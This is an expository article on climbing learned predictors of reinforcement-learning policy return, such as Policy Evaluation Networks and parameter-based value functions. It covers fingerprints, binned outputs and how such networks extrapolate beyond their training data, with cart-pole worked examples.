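# Climbing a learned predictor of policy return past the best returns in its training data

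## Predicting a policy's return from the policy itself

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A policy is a rule, here usually a neural network, that chooses actions from observed states. A return predictor is a separate neural network that estimates how well a policy will perform from a description of the policy alone. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) trained such predictors, then adjusted a policy's weights step by step to raise the predicted return. Some of the resulting policies outperformed every policy in the training data. This result is attractive but a little suspicious, since the predictor had no examples of policies that good.

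### Policies, episodes and returns

In one standard exercise, a pole stands upright on a cart, joined to it by a free hinge, and the cart runs along a frictionless track. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents a widely used simulation of this exercise. At each time step, the policy receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns a reward of 1. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or when the run reaches its step limit (200 steps in the older version, 500 in the newer).

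An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is its total reward. On the cart-pole task, the return is the number of steps the episode lasted. Simple rules do badly on this task. CloudxLab, a training site, tested a rule that reacts only to the pole's lean. Over 500 episodes of up to 200 steps each, the longest lasted 68 steps.

The same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Each episode starts from a slightly different state, and some policies also choose their actions partly at random. The quality of a policy is therefore an average. With θ for the policy's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, the expected return is

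J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r₁ to r_T are the rewards of one episode and the average runs over all the episodes that the policy would produce. J(θ) is also called the true return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory page on reinforcement learning, presents the search for a policy that maximises this quantity as the central problem of the field. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor; the plain sum above counts every step equally.

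Measuring J(θ) requires running episodes. Harb and colleagues ran 100 for each of their cart-pole policies and averaged the returns. Improving J(θ) usually takes more episodes, because its gradient (how J changes with small changes in each weight) can't be computed directly. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that J depends on how the environment responds to the agent, and the agent has no formula for that response to differentiate. Basic policy-gradient methods instead estimate the gradient from episodes of the current policy, take one small step, and then need new episodes from the new policy.

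### From many states to many policies

Most reinforcement learning algorithms also learn a value function, V(s), which estimates the future return of a particular policy starting from state s. The policy is not an input to this function, so the estimates go out of date when the policy changes. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a "moving target" problem, because the algorithm has to keep relearning the value function as the policy improves. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) points out that relearning also overwrites information about earlier policies, and some of that information might have been useful.

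Harb and colleagues instead fix the distribution of starting states and let the policy vary. Their return predictor, Ĵ(θ), takes a description of a policy (its weights, or its actions in a few chosen states) and estimates J(θ). Faccio and colleagues add an intermediate function, V(s, θ), which takes both a state and a policy. Averaging V(s, θ) over the starting states gives J(θ).

There is no doubt that a map from weights to return exists. For an environment with finitely many states, Harb and colleagues write it out:

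J(θ) = d₀ᵀ (I − γP_θ)⁻¹ r_θ.

Here d₀ lists the probabilities of starting in each state, P_θ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy, r_θ gives the average immediate reward in each state, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The inverse matrix equals the sum I + γP_θ + γ²P_θ² + …, so the formula adds up the expected reward after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on, discounted by a factor of γ for each step. In most tasks of interest P_θ and r_θ are unknown, so the predictor learns the map from policy to return from examples, each a policy paired with its measured return.

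Because Ĵ is a neural network, ordinary software can compute its gradient with respect to θ exactly. Ascent then means starting from some policy, finding the small change of weights that raises the predicted return fastest, making it, and repeating, all with the predictor held fixed:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η ∇Ĵ(θ_t),

where η sets the size of the step. Computing these steps costs no new episodes, which is the main reason for wanting a return predictor at all. Harb and colleagues add that one can run many ascents side by side from different starting policies. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, note that the data may come from any policies whatever, even ones that somebody optimised for another purpose, provided that their returns on the present task are known.

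Climbing the predictor requires no new episodes, but training it requires many. Harb and colleagues first ran 1,000 cart-pole policies for 100 episodes each. For Swimmer, a simulated worm, they ran 2,000 policies for 500 episodes each, or one million episodes. The gradient is also exact only as a gradient of Ĵ, and Harb and colleagues call their estimate low in variance but biased. Sampling noise no longer disturbs the steps, but ascent follows the predictor's slope even where that slope is wrong.

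The approach has had mixed results as a way to train agents. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark in which the main early variants could not compete with TD3, a standard algorithm. Bohlinger and Peters later scaled the method up to 4,096 parallel simulations and trained a four-legged "Ant" to walk about as well as standard methods could. Bai and colleagues, whose network takes a state and an action as well as the policy, matched or beat their strongest comparison method on eight tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, though they caution that their experiments do not isolate the policy input's contribution. Both teams keep retraining the network on new experience while the policy improves, so fresh data can correct the network's mistakes, which cannot happen when the predictor is fixed. A related proposal, *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), predicts from an agent's weights how well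 the agent will generalise and adds that prediction to the training objective.

### Predicted gain and real gain

The training return range is the interval between the lowest and highest returns of the policies used to train the predictor. In their cart-pole experiment, where the maximum return was 100, Harb and colleagues kept this range narrow by discarding every randomly generated policy that averaged more than 30, so that anything better would have to come from ascent. These returns are averages, so a policy with a return of 28 may still have scored 45 in a lucky episode.

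The prediction error of a policy is the predicted return minus the true one, e(θ) = Ĵ(θ) − J(θ). It is positive when the predictor overrates the policy. An ascent from θ₀ to θ_T has a real gain, J(θ_T) − J(θ₀), and a predicted gain, Ĵ(θ_T) − Ĵ(θ₀), and only the predicted gain is available to someone who has not run the policies. Subtracting one from the other gives

predicted gain = real gain + e(θ_T) − e(θ₀).

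Suppose the starting policy has a predicted return of 22 and a true return of 20, and the final policy has a predicted return of 75 and a true return of 48. The predicted gain is 53, but the true gain is 28, because the predictor's overestimate grew by 25, from 2 to 27.

Prediction error does harm here only if it changes along the path. If the predictor overrated every policy by 10, each gradient and each predicted gain would still be right. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026), which optimises generated designs against a learned score, proves that if the absolute error is at most ε everywhere on the path, the predicted and true differences between any two points on it disagree by at most 2ε. With ε = 5, a predicted gain of 53 guarantees a real gain of at least 43. In the example above, the error reaches 27, so 2ε is 54 and the predicted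 gain doesn't guarantee a real one, even though the policy did improve.

### Two senses of extrapolation

Saying that ascent "extrapolates" can mean that the final policy's return lies above the training return range (the output sense), or that its weights or behaviour lie far from those of the training policies (the input sense). Either can occur without the other. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, define the input sense for machine learning in general as testing on inputs where the training distribution has no probability. They warn that a neural network's predictions there can be arbitrarily poor unless something is known about the structure of the problem. Distance from the training data is therefore a reason to distrust the predicted return, while a high return is the purpose of ascent.

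A cart-pole policy with only two weights shows how. It pushes right when wφ + b is above zero and left otherwise, where φ is the pole's angle in radians, positive to the right. The episode ends before φ passes 0.21 in either direction, so the policy (w, b) = (1, −1) always pushes left, because φ is never large enough to outweigh the −1, and (1, 1) always pushes right. Each drops the pole in about ten steps. But pushing left is correct when the pole leans left, and pushing right is correct when it leans right. Averaging the two policies' weights gives (1, 0), which pushes towards whichever side the pole leans. CloudxLab tried this kind of rule, and it keeps the pole up several times as long, so its return is far above either policy's.

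The policy (1000, 0) chooses the same action as (1, 0) in every state, so if the training data include (1, 0), moving to (1000, 0) changes the weights greatly without changing the return. Large weights do occur in practice. Bohlinger and Peters found that their policies' weights kept growing during training, so they clipped each weight to between −0.1 and 0.1. Unfamiliar behaviour need not earn a high return either. The policy (−1, 0) always pushes away from the lean, which neither constant policy does, but it drops the pole about as fast as they do.

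Combining existing policies can also improve returns outside cart-pole tasks. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) studies policies that follow, in each state, whichever of several given policies has the highest value there. It shows that such a policy can outperform the best given policy by an arbitrarily large margin, though it cannot always match the optimal policy.

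A predictor can miss a better policy even when that policy lies close to the data. Suppose the data contain the policy with neither good habit, (−1, 0), and the two policies with one habit each. All three last about ten steps. A predictor that adds the habits' separate effects will also predict about ten steps for the policy with both, and nothing in the data contradicts that prediction. Netanyahu and colleagues call this situation "out-of-combination", meaning that each part occurs in the training data but the parts never occur together. Strictly, it is a special case of extrapolating beyond the data, and they can guarantee accurate predictions only under extra conditions, chiefly that the data cover enough of the other combinations and that the outcome has a simple product-like structure in the parts. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) obtains a similar guarantee within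 a restricted class of models and finds that standard neural networks perform poorly on unseen combinations.

On the cart-pole task, only some of the policies between the two constant ones could supply the missing information. The policy's actions do not change until b is within 0.21 of zero, so the true return is flat for most of the way and its slope gives no direction. If the data include policies with b close to zero, and their returns rise as b approaches zero, the predictor can learn that trend and ascent can follow it.

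Distance from the data is awkward to measure for the same reason that (1000, 0) is awkward. Faccio and colleagues find the stored policy with weights closest to those of the climbed policy and plot both returns, which helps to distinguish a new policy from a rediscovered old one. However, closeness in weights can differ considerably from closeness in behaviour. Harb and colleagues acknowledge that ascent may lead into regions of policy space where the predictor has seen few samples.

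Running the climbed policies shows whether their predicted gains are real, but it does not explain how the predictor's error grows during an ascent. That explanation matters most where test episodes are expensive or dangerous. It is also not obvious what limits the error's growth. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* points out that holding the predictor fixed does not limit it, because the optimised input can still move to places where the predictor is inaccurate. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask where a learned model has to be accurate for optimisation to succeed, and find that good average accuracy is not enough.

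## How return predictors are built and climbed

Where a return predictor makes errors depends partly on which policies it was trained on and how they were represented. Harb and colleagues call their predictor a Policy Evaluation Network. They generate random policies, run each one for many episodes, train the network on the results, and freeze it before climbing it. Faccio and colleagues call their predictors parameter-based value functions, and their main algorithms keep running episodes and retraining the predictor throughout the climb.

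### Collecting policies and returns

Harb and colleagues drew each policy's weights at random using Glorot initialisation, a standard scheme that sets the scale of the random numbers according to the size of each layer. On the cart-pole task, they tried linear policies and policies with one hidden layer of 30 units. A linear policy computes a weighted sum of the four observations for each action, then converts the sums into probabilities of pushing left or right. The Swimmer policies also have 30 hidden units, but they output the worm's joint movements directly, with no randomness.

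These policies are untrained, so most are bad. A few random linear policies came close to the best possible return, but the best random policies with a hidden layer scored much lower. Harb and colleagues note that good random policies become harder to find as networks grow. This could be a serious limit on difficult tasks, because if every policy in the data failed equally, the predictor would have no differences in return to learn from.

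### Weights or fingerprints

The predictor takes each policy as a list of numbers. The simplest option is to list all the policy's weights in a fixed order, which Faccio and colleagues do even for policies with two hidden layers. The list can get very long. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States*, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) count about 70,000 weights for a policy with two hidden layers of 256 units.

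Another problem is that different lists can describe the same policy, as (1, 0) and (1000, 0) did for the two-weight cart-pole rule. A hidden layer adds many more such lists. Swapping two hidden units, with their connections, rearranges the list without changing any action, and 30 units have about 2.7 × 10³² possible orderings. If the units use the common ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves every action unchanged. Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies*, give these symmetries as a reason to avoid raw weights once a policy has a hidden layer. A predictor that takes raw weights has to learn from examples that all these lists give the same return.

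Harb and colleagues' alternative is the fingerprint, which describes a policy by its actions. The predictor contains n artificial states, s₁ to s_n, called probing states. To evaluate a policy, the software feeds each probing state to the policy, collects the resulting actions, and passes them to an ordinary neural network U:

Ĵ(θ) = U(π_θ(s₁), …, π_θ(s_n)),

where π_θ(s) is the policy's output in state s. This takes no episodes. Harb and colleagues use 20 probing states. On the cart-pole task each one yields two probabilities, so the fingerprint has 40 numbers, whereas the policy with a hidden layer has about 200 weights.

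The probing states start as random noise. Training adjusts them together with the weights of U, because the prediction error has a gradient with respect to both. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues compare this to a teacher who learns which questions to ask students and how to mark the answers. When they applied the method to networks that classify handwritten digits, the probing states came to look like digits during training. Probing states don't have to be physically possible. In one experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, two of the five matched no valid position.

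For linear policies, giving the predictor a fingerprint is equivalent to giving it the policy's weights. A linear policy with one continuous action outputs θᵀs in state s, so probing it in n states gives the numbers θᵀs₁, …, θᵀs_n. If a predictor instead takes θ as input and has n hidden units in its first layer, unit i computes θᵀw_i before any activation function, where w_i holds the unit's incoming weights. If w_i = s_i for every unit, the two predictors compute the same n numbers, and the rest of their computation can be identical too. Choosing n probing states is therefore the same as choosing the incoming weights of n hidden units. Consistent with this, Harb and colleagues found that the two inputs worked about equally well for linear cart-pole policies.

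The equivalence fails once the policy has a hidden layer, because its actions are no longer weighted sums of its weights. Each layer's weights multiply the previous layer's outputs, with a nonlinear function in between. Running the policy to produce a fingerprint performs this calculation, whereas a raw-weight predictor would have to learn to reproduce it. In Harb and colleagues' cart-pole experiment with a hidden layer, ascent worked with fingerprints and failed with raw weights.

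Later comparisons disagree on whether raw weights or fingerprints are the better input. Faccio and colleagues used raw weights successfully for policies with two hidden layers of 64 units, and concluded that their tasks did not require fingerprints. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues then compared the two inputs on policies of that size. Fingerprints did better on Swimmer, but on Hopper a change in how the algorithm sampled old data was also important. Bohlinger and Peters found that raw weights beat a fingerprint of 200 probing states on their Ant task. They clipped the weights, which may have helped by keeping the raw inputs within a narrow range. The best input seems to depend on the task and the training method, and the symmetry argument alone is not enough to determine it.

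### What a fingerprint leaves out

The choice of input also affects the direction of ascent. With a fingerprint, the chain rule gives

∇Ĵ(θ) = Σ_k (∂a_k/∂θ)ᵀ ∂U/∂a_k,

where a_k = π_θ(s_k) is the action in probing state k. Each term combines the effect of the weights on that action with the effect of the action on the prediction. As Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues point out, the gradient ignores any change of weights that leaves all the probing actions the same. Ascent therefore wastes no effort on changes like the rescaling above.

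The drawback is that the predictor gives the same score to any two policies that take the same actions in the probing states, however much they differ elsewhere. Ascent changes the policy's actions in other states only as a side effect, because the same weights determine its actions everywhere.

On some tasks, a few states are enough to determine most of a policy's behaviour. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues took three probing states learned for Swimmer and recorded a near-optimal policy's actions in them. They trained a randomly initialised policy to reproduce only those three actions, and it earned a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original. Other tasks need more states, such as Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, where the method needed at least 50 to reach a return above 2,000.

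Faccio (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Evaluators and Generators of Policies*, sees a weakness in using the same probing states for every policy, because good policies may encounter very different states from bad ones. This matters especially for ascent, since probing states chosen in training to distinguish bad policies may be a poor test of the better policies that ascent is meant to find. Faccio proposes a recurrent predictor that computes each new probing state from the policy's actions in the earlier ones, but he had not yet tested it on reinforcement learning tasks.

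Fingerprints also require policies whose outputs change smoothly with their weights. The two-weight cart-pole rule described earlier only pushes left or right, so a tiny change of weights usually changes no action, and the gradient is zero. Harb and colleagues avoid this by using cart-pole policies that output probabilities. Predictors that take raw weights don't have this restriction, because their gradient never passes through the policy. However, a fingerprint predictor can handle policies with a different architecture from those in its training data. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues trained one on deep networks and then used it to improve a linear policy.

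### A single number or a set of bins

Faccio and colleagues' simplest predictor outputs one number. They train it to minimise the squared difference between that number and an observed return, r, from a single episode. One episode is a noisy measurement, but for any given policy

E[(r − Ĵ(θ))²] = (J(θ) − Ĵ(θ))² + Var(r).

The variance term does not depend on the predictor, so the expected loss is lowest when Ĵ(θ) equals the true return. In practice each policy contributes only one return, so the noise averages out only to the extent that the predictor pools information from similar policies.

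Harb and colleagues have their network predict a whole distribution of returns. They take the lowest and highest returns in the dataset, G_min and G_max, and divide the interval between them into m bins of equal width,

h = (G_max − G_min)/m.

They use 41 bins for cart-pole and 51 for Swimmer. The network outputs a probability ψ_i(θ) for each bin, numbered from 0 to m − 1. The predicted return is the sum of the bins' midpoints, weighted by these probabilities:

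Ĵ(θ) = Σ_{i=0}^{m−1} ψ_i(θ) (G_min + h/2 + ih).

Suppose the returns run from 10 to 50 and there are four bins, each 10 wide, with midpoints of 15, 25, 35 and 45. If the network gives the bins probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the predicted return is 7.5 + 7.5 + 3.5 + 4.5 = 23. With this formula, no prediction can exceed the top midpoint, here 45.

To train the network, Harb and colleagues turn each policy's measured returns into a histogram over the same bins, P̂, and minimise the KL divergence between the histogram and the prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

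D_KL(P̂ ‖ ψ) = Σ_i P̂_i ln(P̂_i/ψ_i).

The loss is zero only when the predicted and observed distributions match. If 100 episodes of the policy above produce 50 returns in the lowest bin, 30 in the next, 20 in the third and none in the highest, the predictions for the first two bins are correct and those bins add nothing to the loss. The third bin adds 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.14, and the empty bin adds zero. Training reduces the loss by moving predicted probability from the highest bin to the third.

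A histogram keeps information that an average discards. A policy that always scores close to 22 and one that usually scores 15 but occasionally scores 45 can have the same average, but they give the network different targets. Harb and colleagues also say that predicting bins regularises the network, discouraging it from fitting chance patterns in the training data. However, binning introduces some rounding error, since moving a return to the midpoint of its bin can shift it by up to h/2.

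### Climbing a frozen predictor

After training, Harb and colleagues freeze the predictor, create five new random policies, and improve each one with the ascent rule given earlier. With bins, the gradient of Ĵ is the sum of the gradients of the ψ_i, each multiplied by the midpoint of its bin. The probabilities always add up to 1, so ascent can raise the prediction only by moving probability from lower bins to higher ones. In the four-bin example, moving a probability of 0.1 from the lowest bin to the highest raises the predicted return by 3.

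Harb and colleagues took 100 ascent steps with linear cart-pole policies, 400 with the hidden-layer policies and 1,000 on Swimmer. They used Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients. Ascent can therefore keep moving quickly where the predictor is nearly flat, even though the gradient there is small.

The rule does not specify when to stop. Harb and colleagues' pseudocode runs the policy in the environment after every step, records its return, and outputs the policy with the highest recorded return once all the ascents are finished. Choosing the policy with the highest predicted return would usually mean going on to the last step, because each step aims to raise that prediction. The new episodes never influence the direction of ascent, but they determine which policy is chosen, so describing the results as "zero-shot", as they do, is accurate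 for the steps but not for the stopping point.

Measuring the true return at each step can make a large difference. If the true return rises for 150 steps and then falls for 250, measurement can recover a policy from around step 150, while the policy at step 400 might still have the highest predicted return. Measurement also needs far fewer episodes than collecting the training data. At one episode per step, five ascents of 400 steps use 2,000 episodes, against 100,000 for the cart-pole dataset. On Swimmer the figures are 5,000 and one million. Where even a few thousand episodes would be dangerous or expensive, the policies can't be measured this way, and the result could be much worse than the published curves suggest.

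Picking the policy with the highest recorded return also overstates how good that policy is. Suppose 100 policies near the end of an ascent all have a true return of 60, and single-episode returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 100 recorded returns will typically be about 85. The extra 25 is luck, and would appear even if the predictor were perfect. Running the chosen policy for new episodes gives an unbiased estimate of its true return, and averaging several episodes at each step of the ascent would reduce the overstatement.

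### Climbing while the predictor learns

Faccio and colleagues' basic algorithm interleaves data collection, training and ascent. In each cycle, it:

1. adds random noise to the current policy's weights and runs one episode with the noisy policy;
2. stores the noisy weights and the return in a memory called a replay buffer;
3. updates the predictor ten times, each time on 16 stored examples;
4. takes ten ascent steps from the current policy's original weights, with the predictor held fixed.

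Faccio and colleagues explain that without noise, the algorithm can get stuck at a local optimum. The noise provides policies on all sides of the current one, so the predictor can learn which changes help. The short bursts of ascent also limit how far the policy can move before it is tested. If ascent reaches a policy whose return the predictor overestimates, the next episode runs a slightly altered copy of that policy, and the lower-than-predicted return is added to the training data.

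On tasks like Hopper, bad policies fall over quickly, so the algorithm tries many of them early on, and their records crowd out those of better policies in the replay buffer. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues therefore sample recent policies more often. A policy stored x episodes ago gets a sampling weight of 1/x^1.1, so one from 100 episodes ago is about 160 times less likely to be picked than the newest.

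A predictor trained in this way mostly learns about policies near the current one. Faccio tested climbing a frozen predictor of this kind from new random policies. With linear policies, the return regularly rose to a peak and then declined, which he attributes to policies entering regions with no data. He suggests using the width of these peaks to decide how many ascent steps to take between updates of the predictor. With deep policies the climbs went much worse, and some worked better early in training than later. He tentatively suggests that this is because the stored policies were far from the random starting points by the later stages. Harb and colleagues' ascents avoid this problem because their starting policies come from the same random process as their training policies.

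### Variants of the predictor and the climb

Both designs so far learn from an episode only after it ends. Faccio and colleagues' V(s, θ), which predicts the return from state s onwards, can learn from a single time step. If the policy moves from s to s′ and earns a reward r, the training target for V(s, θ) is r + γV(s′, θ), where γ is the discount factor. The predictor can therefore credit a good action in an otherwise bad episode. These targets are less noisy than full returns, but they contain the predictor's own errors. To climb, the algorithm averages V(s, θ) over stored states and follows the gradient of that average with respect to θ.

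Another version, Q(s, a, θ), also takes the action a. One part of its gradient passes through the policy's choice of action, and the other through the policy input θ. DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, uses only the action part. When Faccio and colleagues removed the policy-input part from their own method, performance dropped significantly on Swimmer and less on Hopper. Bai and colleagues' network belongs to this family, and its fingerprint of the policy includes hidden activations as well as actions.

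Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues use a return predictor without climbing it to the highest possible score. They train a second network, the generator G, which takes a requested return c and outputs the weights of a complete policy. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

(Ĵ(G(c)) − c)²,

so it aims for policies whose predicted return matches the request. After each episode, the algorithm retrains both networks and makes a new request. Requesting 20 more than the best return so far worked slightly better than requesting the best return itself. Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues warn against asking for far more than that, because the generator would then produce policies unlike any in the training data, and they do not expect it to deliver the requested return.

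## What the predictor outputs beyond its data

A return predictor outputs a number for any policy, including policies unlike any in its training data. For those policies, no measured return constrains the output, which depends instead on the network's design: the output layer, the activation functions, any normalisation between layers, and the kind of input.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the design can matter. Suppose a policy has a single weight, x, and its true return is J(x) = 20x − x². The return peaks at 100 when x = 10 and falls back to 0 at x = 20. The training policies have values of x evenly spaced between 0 and 2, so their returns run from 0 to 36. The curve is almost straight over that short interval, and the least-squares line through it is

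Ĵ(x) = 18x + 2/3.

Subtracting the true return from the prediction gives the error, e(x) = (x − 1)² − 1/3. Its size never exceeds 2/3 within the range of the training data, but outside that range it grows with the square of the distance from x = 1. The table compares this line with two other predictors that could fit the same data about as well. One cannot output more than about 36, and the other gradually reverts to the average training return, 18.7.

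| x | True return | Straight line | Capped | Reverting to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 36.7 | about 36 | about 36 |
| 5 | 75 | 90.7 | about 36 | falling towards 18.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 180.7 | about 36 | falling towards 18.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 360.7 | about 36 | about 18.7 |

The straight line is the most accurate of the three at x = 5 and by far the least accurate at x = 20. Testing the predictors on more policies with x between 0 and 2 would not reveal this. The line has a slope of 18 everywhere, so ascent on it never stops. Until x = 10, each step raises the true return, even though the line overestimates it. After that the true return falls, and beyond x = 18 the policy is worse than the best one in the training data.

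### The ceiling on binned predictors

Harb and colleagues' predictor can output at most the midpoint of its top bin, G_max − h/2, where h is the bin width, so it can never predict a return above the best in its training data. In the example above, 41 bins would each be about 0.88 wide, and the highest possible prediction would be 35.6.

However, G_max, the highest return in the dataset, comes from a single episode, whereas the limit of 30 on the cart-pole training policies applied to their average returns. Suppose the shortest episode in such a dataset lasted 8 steps and the longest lasted 80. With 41 bins, the predictor's ceiling would be about 79, more than twice the best training policy's average. On a noisy task, a binned predictor can therefore output returns well above the training policies' averages. If each policy earned nearly the same return in every episode, the ceiling would be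 close to the best training policy's average.

Ascent can still find policies whose true returns are above the ceiling, because it needs only a slope that points the right way. The network computes a score z_i for each bin and converts the scores into probabilities ψ_i with a softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e^(z_i/τ). The constant τ, the temperature, is 3 in Harb and colleagues' main experiments. Differentiating the predicted return gives

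∂Ĵ/∂z_i = ψ_i (g_i − Ĵ)/τ,

where g_i is the midpoint of bin i. Raising the score of any bin above the current prediction therefore raises the prediction. Take the earlier four-bin example, with midpoints of 15, 25, 35 and 45, a probability of 0.1 on the top bin and a predicted return of 23. With τ = 1, the derivative for the top bin is 0.1 × 22 = 2.2. If ascent moves 99% of the probability into the top bin and leaves 1% in the lowest, the prediction is 44.7 and the derivative is only 0.3. At 99.9% it is 0.03.

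Before the gradient vanishes, it may well point to policies better than any in the data. If steering towards the pole's lean makes long episodes more common among mediocre policies, raising the top bin's probability means steering that way more consistently, as a good policy does. Once nearly all the probability is in the top bin, the predictor can no longer distinguish a good policy from a better one. In the cart-pole case with a ceiling of 79, it could predict about 79 for both a policy with a true return of 85 and one with a true return of 100. The prediction error is then negative, so the predicted gain can understate the real one.

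The cap also limits overestimates. At x = 20 in the example, a capped predictor is wrong by about 36, while the straight line is wrong by 361.

### Straight-line continuation

A predictor that outputs a single number has no built-in ceiling. If it uses ReLU units, its output is likely to continue in straight lines beyond the training data. Each unit is linear on either side of a breakpoint, where its input crosses zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. A straight path in any direction eventually crosses its last breakpoint, and the output follows one line from then on.

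Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks become nearly linear almost as soon as the input leaves the data. They trained networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs outside the training range, along directions from the origin. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. Xu and colleagues also proved a version of this result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error. Along a given direction v, the network's slope approaches a constant β_v that depends on v and the training data. The difference between the slope and β_v shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

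Continuing in a straight line beyond the data is correct if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues' networks generally failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they extrapolated linear functions well when the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors on linear functions were much larger when one input had the same value throughout the training data, or when some inputs were always negative. A return predictor that takes raw policy weights as input would have the same difficulty if one weight hardly varied among the training policies.

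The way the true function bends determines whether the extrapolated line is too high or too low. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network on x² between −3 and 3. Continuing the slope at x = 3 gives about 6x − 9, or 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The line is too low because the curve bends upwards. On any task with a maximum return, however, rising returns must eventually level off or fall. In cart-pole, for example, the step limit caps the return, so a line that keeps rising will at some point predict an impossible return.

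A closer fit to the training data does not remove this problem. In the one-dimensional example, a network that followed the curve exactly up to x = 2 would have a slope of 16 there. If it continued at that slope, it would predict 164 at x = 10, which is closer than the least-squares line's 180.7 but still far above the true value of 100.

Other activation functions change the shape of the predictions beyond the training data. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares three networks that predict how far soil settles under a load. All three were trained on the first two years and had errors of about 2 to 3 mm over that period. When the predictions ran to ten years, the ReLU network's error was 104 mm, because its predicted settlement kept growing in a straight line. The predictions of the tanh and sigmoid networks, whose units have bounded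 outputs, levelled off too early and had errors of 32 mm.

A network can level off outside its training data at a different value from the one it had at the edge. Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network, fit to x², levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although x² is 9 at both edges of the training range. A return predictor with bounded units could likewise level off well above every return in its data.

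Rocha and colleagues found that the outputs of 14 of 15 networks using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in modern language models, grew on both sides. A single GELU unit rises on one side and flattens on the other, but these networks grew on both because they contained units facing in both directions.

### Drifting back to a constant

Neural networks with many inputs often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As the inputs differed more from the training data, the outputs tended towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. That prediction is the average training label for a network trained on squared error, and it would be the average training histogram for a return predictor trained on histograms.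 The mean of that histogram is also roughly the average training return.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the signals inside the network. Training makes each layer's weights respond strongly to patterns common in the data. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signals shrink from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input, which together produce something close to the average label.

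The drift can make a system more cautious. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues used a network to predict the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes, or for abstaining. A correct class earned 1, a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. Always choosing the same class would earn −3.5 on average over the training data. As the researchers added noise to the test images, the predicted rewards for the classes moved towards −3.5, so the system abstained more often.

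Ascent on a return predictor that behaved this way would stop near the edge of the data, because the predicted return would fall farther out. In the one-dimensional example, the prediction would fall from 36 towards 18.7 as x moved far beyond 2. Ascent would miss the better policies around x = 10 but also avoid the worthless one at x = 20.

This protection is less dependable when a policy has many weights, because ascent chooses changes that raise the output, unlike blurring or rotating an image. Kang and colleagues tested one case of deliberate optimisation, altering images of handwritten digits using the gradient of a classifier's error. The altered images were easy to distinguish from the training images, yet the outputs moved away from the constant and the signals inside the network grew. They suggest that the optimisation aligned the inputs with the network's weights. Ascent on a return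 predictor could do the same, even if random changes of equal size would make the prediction revert to the constant.

The drift can also fail without optimisation. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs showed the drift when Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, but predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Similarly, if a behaviour goes with high returns in the training data, a return predictor could mistakenly predict ever higher returns as that behaviour becomes more extreme.

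### Which behaviour to expect

Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread, explains much of why some networks extrapolate in straight lines and others level off to constants. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that for infinitely wide ReLU networks without it, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the expected output stays bounded for any finite training set. In their small experiments, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones quickly levelled off.

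The number of inputs also affects whether predictions grow without limit. Ziomek and colleagues note that with very many inputs, most pairs of training examples are nearly perpendicular, and the conditions that guarantee unlimited growth rarely hold. Rocha and colleagues similarly expect unlimited growth in regression networks with few inputs and no normalisation, and constant outputs in networks with a softmax output, normalisation or many inputs.

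Results on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also suggest that predictions become constant far from the data. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that when transformers infer a function from examples, their outputs level off at fixed limits once the inputs leave the training range. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data give the same prediction for every query far enough from the data, if an assumption about their attention layers holds. These results are less relevant to return predictors, which are usually simpler networks.

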